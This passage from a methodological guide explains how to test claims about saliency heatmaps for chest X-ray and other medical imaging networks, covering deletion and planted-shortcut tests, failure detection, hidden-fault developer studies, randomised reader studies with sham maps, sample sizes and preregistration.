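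DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early studies of AI in clinical practice, so it concentrates on what people do with the system. It recommends that researchers describe the output and how users see it, evaluate human factors, and report errors and how often users agreed with the AI's recommendations. In a study with heatmaps, the agreement figures would be most informative if reported separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

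CLIX-M, a 2025 checklist for explanations in clinical decision support, combines clinicians' judgements with technical properties such as consistency. Like the FDA scientists' scorecard, it could make weak explanations easier to spot, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the tests used to complete it.

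## What validation would each claim need?

Regulators and guidelines mostly leave developers to choose how to test a heatmap, and the right choice depends on what they want to claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) write in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." Researchers who have measured only how well their heatmaps overlap with tumours need a different study before they can say that clinicians will make fewer mistakes.

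### From cheap tests to expensive ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Functionally grounded tests use a formal measure, such as a deletion score, and involve no people. In human-grounded tests, people do a simplified task, such as guessing the network's output from its explanation. In application-grounded tests, experts do the real task or something close to it, such as radiologists diagnosing patients.

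Each level costs more than the one before but is closer to clinical practice. Gambetti and colleagues advise against using the middle level in medicine when the participants are lay people, and recommend testing real experts on real tasks wherever possible.

Reader studies are good tests of claims about clinicians, but a more expensive test isn't stronger evidence for every claim. Radiologists might make better decisions with a heatmap that misrepresents what the network relies on, so even a large reader study can't establish that the network relies on signs of the disease. A deletion test run on a single computer is better evidence for that claim.

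| Claim | Test | Comparison | Measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses the disease, and the map shows it | Cover the disease, delete what the map ranks highest, and plant shortcuts | Healthy areas of the same size, random deletion order, and networks without the shortcut | Change in the class score, and share of planted shortcuts identified | Covering the disease matters no more than covering healthy tissue, or the maps look the same with and without the shortcut |
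| This prediction is right | Score every map without knowing which predictions are wrong, including at new hospitals | The model's confidence alone | Improvement in failure detection | The confidence interval rules out a useful improvement |
| Developers can find faults | Give developers networks with hidden faults, mixed with sound ones | The same task without maps | Faults found, and false reports about sound networks | Developers find no more faults, or their extra finds come with as many extra false reports |
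| Clinicians decide better | Randomised reader study | No AI, AI alone, and AI with a sham map | Accuracy, separately for right and wrong predictions | The confidence interval rules out a useful gain over AI alone |

The tests for the first two claims can run on existing images without participants. The tests for the other two need participants, who must be clinicians for the last claim.

### The network uses the disease

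This claim has two parts: that the network relies on the disease, and that the map shows what the network relies on.

To test the network, a developer can cover the area radiologists marked, record how far the score falls, and then do the same with healthy areas of equal size. Some of the healthy areas should be close to the disease, because another patch of lung is a fairer control than a patch of shoulder.

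The developer should also obscure the areas in more than one way. When Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent on X-rays from Hanoi, covering the marked area in grey reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.57 more than covering a random area did. When they blurred the areas instead, the difference was 0.69, so the grey squares alone did not explain the result.

Artificial images allow a cleaner comparison. Lago and colleagues could generate the same mammogram with and without a lesion, so nothing else differed. But a network may respond differently to real lesions.

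A randomisation test is an easy first check of the map, and a deletion test should include deletion in random order as a baseline. A test with planted shortcuts is more demanding because the developer knows the answer. Suppose a developer trains ten networks on X-rays in which a hospital tag marks most cases of the disease, and ten on X-rays in which the tag is unrelated to it. The developer adds the tag to new images and confirms that only the first ten networks rely on it. Someone who doesn't know which networks are which then uses the maps to identify those that rely on the tag. If they correctly flag nine of the ten that do but also flag eight of the ten that don't, the maps are of little use for detecting this shortcut.

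The planted cues should include one with no specific location, such as overall image sharpness, and one that overlaps the disease, as a chest drain often does. If the maps reveal only the tag, the developer cannot claim that they reveal other kinds of cue.

Testing many diseases raises the risk of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Sadanandan and Behzadan corrected for this across the ten findings in their localisation tests. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree, and Akter and colleagues recommend reporting the disagreement instead of drawing a single favourable conclusion.

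### This prediction is right

To test this claim, researchers have to score the maps for every test case, not just a selected few. They can do this with a formula, as Chapagai and colleagues did in their chest X-ray study.

If radiologists score the maps, a second group should see the same X-rays and predictions without maps. Hiding the true labels isn't quite enough, because a radiologist who can see the X-ray under the colours may notice that the diagnosis is wrong and then call the map misplaced. Only errors that radiologists with maps catch and those without maps miss should be credited to the maps.

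The analysis also has to allow for clustering, because mistakes on the same patient are likely to resemble one another. The NIH test set in the study by Chapagai and colleagues had 21,834 X-rays from 6,161 patients, and each network made up to 12 decisions per X-ray. The researchers therefore kept each patient's X-rays together when they split the data in half, to fit the detector on one half and test it on the other. They also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole patients. Treating every decision as independent would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

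In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) set out three further requirements. Researchers should test a score against the classifier's actual errors, not against a label for unusual images. They should include several kinds of change in the data, such as new sites and corrupted images. Their measure should also account for any effect on the classifier itself.

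This last requirement matters when developers retrain a network to improve its heatmaps. Suppose the new network makes all the old mistakes plus 50 that are easy to catch. Those 50 could raise its AUROC for failure detection even though the network is worse. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the measure that Bungert and colleagues used, the error rate averaged as the least confident cases are removed. On this measure, the 50 extra mistakes would count against the new network. The softmax score did best overall in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, so it is the natural baseline for heatmaps too.

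### What a warning would be worth

AUROC and similar measures can make a warning system seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. Suppose a network reads 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. A warning based on its heatmaps catches 60% of the errors (30 cases) but also goes off for 20% of the correct predictions (190 cases).

| | Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
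| Warning | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| No warning | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 warnings, 30 are real, or about 14%. A doctor would have to check more than seven warnings, on average, to find one error, and might soon start to ignore them. Yet this system's AUROC is 0.70, higher than the AUROC of the confidence margin for positive findings at any site in the chest X-ray study. For half of the warnings to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3%.

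The same system would look much better on a test set in which half the predictions were wrong, because 75% of its warnings would then be correct. Researchers who add errors to a test set should recalculate this figure for the error rate expected in a hospital.

The researchers should compare the maps with the model's confidence, using the same number of warnings for each. If the 220 least confident predictions include 35 errors, the hospital would do better to use confidence instead of the maps. If the two methods catch different errors, combining them might work better than either alone, but the researchers would have to finalize the rule for combining them before testing it at a new hospital. A rule fitted at the NIH made failure detection worse in Hanoi.

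The precision of these results depends more on the number of errors than on the number of cases. With 50 errors, an estimated catch rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. With only a dozen errors, the interval would be too wide to conclude much about the catch rate.

### Developers can find faults

Doshi-Velez and Kim list better identification of errors as one outcome that an application-grounded study could measure. Here the experts are developers, and their task is to find out what is wrong with a network.

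One team would prepare a set of networks, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as reliance on chest drains or image contrast, or poor training data for one group of patients. The team would confirm each fault by changing the cue and measuring the effect on the predictions.

A second group of developers, who know nothing about the faults, would then examine the networks for a fixed time. All would get the data and the usual performance figures, and a random half would also get heatmaps. Everyone would have to say what the fault is. The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues came close to this design, but its participants rated whether they would recommend a network, rather than naming its fault.

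The sound networks are essential because maps can highlight a tag that a network ignores. Suppose developers find 60% of the faults with maps and 45% without, but also report a fault in 40% of the sound networks with maps and 10% without. The maps have mostly made the developers more suspicious. That might be acceptable if checking each reported fault takes an hour, but not if it takes a month.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing a method with explanations written by people. In this study, a third group could get an accurate written hint from the team that planted the fault. If the hint doesn't help, the task is probably too hard to test the maps. If it helps far more than the maps do, a better method could improve on them.

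Finding a fault is useful only if someone can fix it, so the developers should also try to repair the network. The first team should test it on images without the misleading cue.

### Clinicians decide better

The fourth claim needs a randomised reader study with four arms: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, the prediction with its map, and the prediction with a sham map. Comparing the first two arms shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of adding the map. Comparing the third and fourth shows whether that effect depends on the map's information about the patient.

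A sham heatmap could test whether doctors gain confidence from seeing any map, regardless of what it shows. A convincing sham could be another patient's map for the same predicted finding, resized to fit the chest. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a similar placebo control for written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, and the control indicated that the presence of text, not its content, caused the rise. Language models stood in for human readers, so the result is weak evidence about doctors.

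If radiologists do equally well with the real map and the sham, and better with either than with the prediction alone, the benefit probably comes from something like a second look at the X-ray. If they do better with the real map than with the sham but no better than with the prediction alone, the sham has misled them. Researchers therefore need to compare the real map with both the sham and the prediction alone. The sham works less well for findings that are always in the same place, such as an enlarged heart, because another patient's map would be nearly right for this patient too.

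*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, by Senoner and colleagues, reports an experiment in which radiologists performed better with heatmaps. One group saw the AI's score, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. This design can show that the heatmap helped, but not whether a sham heatmap would have helped as much.

Researchers have given clinicians sham explanations before. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses in ten cases with faulty explanations. The researchers had shuffled the features and their supposed contributions without telling the clinicians.

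*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned trial that is much larger and uses a sham AI instead of a sham map. Radiologists at 25 Chinese hospitals look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on CT scans of the head. In earlier tests, the real AI found 93% of patients with aneurysms and the sham found 2%, but their false alarm rates were almost the same. Radiologists read each scan alone before seeing any extra suggestions, which makes it harder to guess which AI is in use. The researchers also plan to measure how well the blinding works.

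In a pilot study, 28 radiologists did not perform meaningfully worse with a sham AI than when reading alone. A sham map beside a real prediction could be more misleading, so testing that combination on old scans with known diagnoses would be safer.

### Choosing the cases

The study has to include enough cases where the AI is wrong to analyse them separately. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), which included saliency maps, set the AI's accuracy at 67%. Researchers also often add cases of disease. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 500 cases, half of them cancers, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see.

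Including many wrong AI predictions makes a study efficient, but it can change the overall result. Suppose a map raises accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6 when the AI is wrong. If a third of the predictions are wrong, the map lowers overall accuracy by about 0.7 points. If 5% are wrong, it raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Researchers should report both effects and then weight them by the error rate expected in practice. The weighted result is still approximate, because doctors who see many errors in a study may become more careful than they would be at work.

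The errors should be real mistakes by the network, because errors created by reversing correct predictions at random would probably be easier to spot than a confident false alarm caused by something that looks like disease.

### How many readers and cases?

If ten radiologists each read 200 cases, the study has 2,000 decisions but only ten radiologists. They will differ in skill and in how much the map helps them, and some cases will be hard for everyone. The standard methods for such studies, called multi-reader multi-case analysis, account for variation among both radiologists and cases (Gallas, 2022, *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*), so the results can apply to other radiologists and patients.

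A common model, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use to plan sample sizes, is

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the measured performance, such as the AUROC, of reader j in condition i. The term μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of condition i, and Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than average. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ allows the condition to help some readers more than others. The error εᵢⱼ is correlated between readers and conditions because everyone reads the same cases.

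More cases reduce the error, but they can't show how the map would affect radiologists who weren't in the study. Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC, a similar study would need 170 cases with six radiologists or 213 with five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

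They recommend at least four readers, preferably more. With fewer, researchers can treat the readers as fixed, which requires far fewer cases, but the conclusion then applies only to those readers.

These numbers depend on the task, and studies of heatmaps will often need to be larger because the effects are smaller. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as much data. Jabbour and colleagues found a difference of only 1.5 percentage points between predictions with and without heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues found that the median study of explanations had ten clinicians.

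Researchers also have to decide which radiologists read which cases, and under which conditions. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a fully crossed study, in which every reader sees every case in every condition, in random order, often with at least a month between readings of the same case. With four conditions and month-long gaps, that would take at least three months, and readers might notice that a patient's map had changed. It may be better for each radiologist to read each case once, with the conditions rotated so that every case is read in all four across the group. This requires more readers, but none of them can be influenced by remembering an earlier reading of the same case.

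Participants' attitudes can also carry over from one condition to the next. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a preregistered study of 85 clinical participants, compared AI advice alone with advice plus a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers repeatedly told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that a bad experience with one would not affect trust in the next.

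### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Four arms can be paired in six ways. Reporting each comparison separately for right and wrong predictions, and for sensitivity and specificity, gives 24 results. About one of these would look significant by chance even if the map had no effect. Researchers can guard against this through preregistration, which means publishing the main comparison, measure and analysis before collecting the data. For heatmaps, the preregistration should also fix the method, layer and colour scale, since researchers could otherwise choose whichever version worked best. They can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those results exploratory, as Chapagai and colleagues did.

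The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports that AI slightly improved readers' AUROC but did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy. AUROC depends on how readers rank patients by suspicion, but patients are affected by whether readers call them back. To support the claim that clinicians decide better, a study should use their decisions as its main measure.

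Researchers should also state the smallest gain that would matter, because a non-significant result does not refute a claim. Lukassen and colleagues considered an effect negligible if it changed the odds of a correct answer by anything from a 16% fall to a 20% rise. They called two conditions equivalent only if there was a 95% probability that the true effect lay in this range. In their first experiment, they compared the full set of information, including the explanation, with the most basic version, and the probability was only 35%. That result neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out.

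### Rewriting "the heatmaps build trust"

This sentence leaves out whose trust the maps build and whether that trust is warranted. A better measure is the share of right predictions that clinicians accept minus the share of wrong predictions they accept. In the earlier invented example of a doctor reviewing flags, this gap was 30 percentage points without a map and the same with the map that made every flag more convincing. It rose to 50 with the map that helped the doctor tell right flags from wrong ones, so only that map made trust more warranted.

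Researchers who have run the reader study could fill in this template:

> [Number and type of clinicians] used [network and version] on [number] cases from [hospitals]. The network was wrong on [number] of these cases. When shown a heatmap made with [map method, layer and colour scale], the clinicians accepted [%] of right predictions and [%] of wrong ones. The figures were [%] and [%] with the prediction alone, and [%] and [%] with a sham map. Compared with the prediction alone, the heatmap changed the gap between acceptance of right and wrong predictions by [estimate and confidence interval]. The researchers chose this measure [before or after] seeing the results. They did not test [remaining claims].

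Researchers with less evidence can still write something accurate. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Evidence | A sentence it can support |
|---|---|
| Six maps chosen by hand | "In these six examples, the Grad-CAM values were highest over the lungs." |
| Localisation on every test case | "The brightest point fell inside the marked area in 55% of cases, compared with 40% for a map that was the same for every patient." |
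| Deletion test | "Deleting the areas that the map ranked highest lowered the score faster than deleting areas at random." |
| Failure detection at new hospitals | "Adding the maps to the model's confidence changed the AUROC by 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.007." |
| Hidden-fault study | "Developers found 12 of 20 planted faults with the maps and 9 of 20 without, and wrongly reported faults in 2 of 20 sound networks in both groups." |
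| Questionnaire | "Seven of ten radiologists said that the maps increased their trust. The study did not measure whether they relied on the right predictions." |
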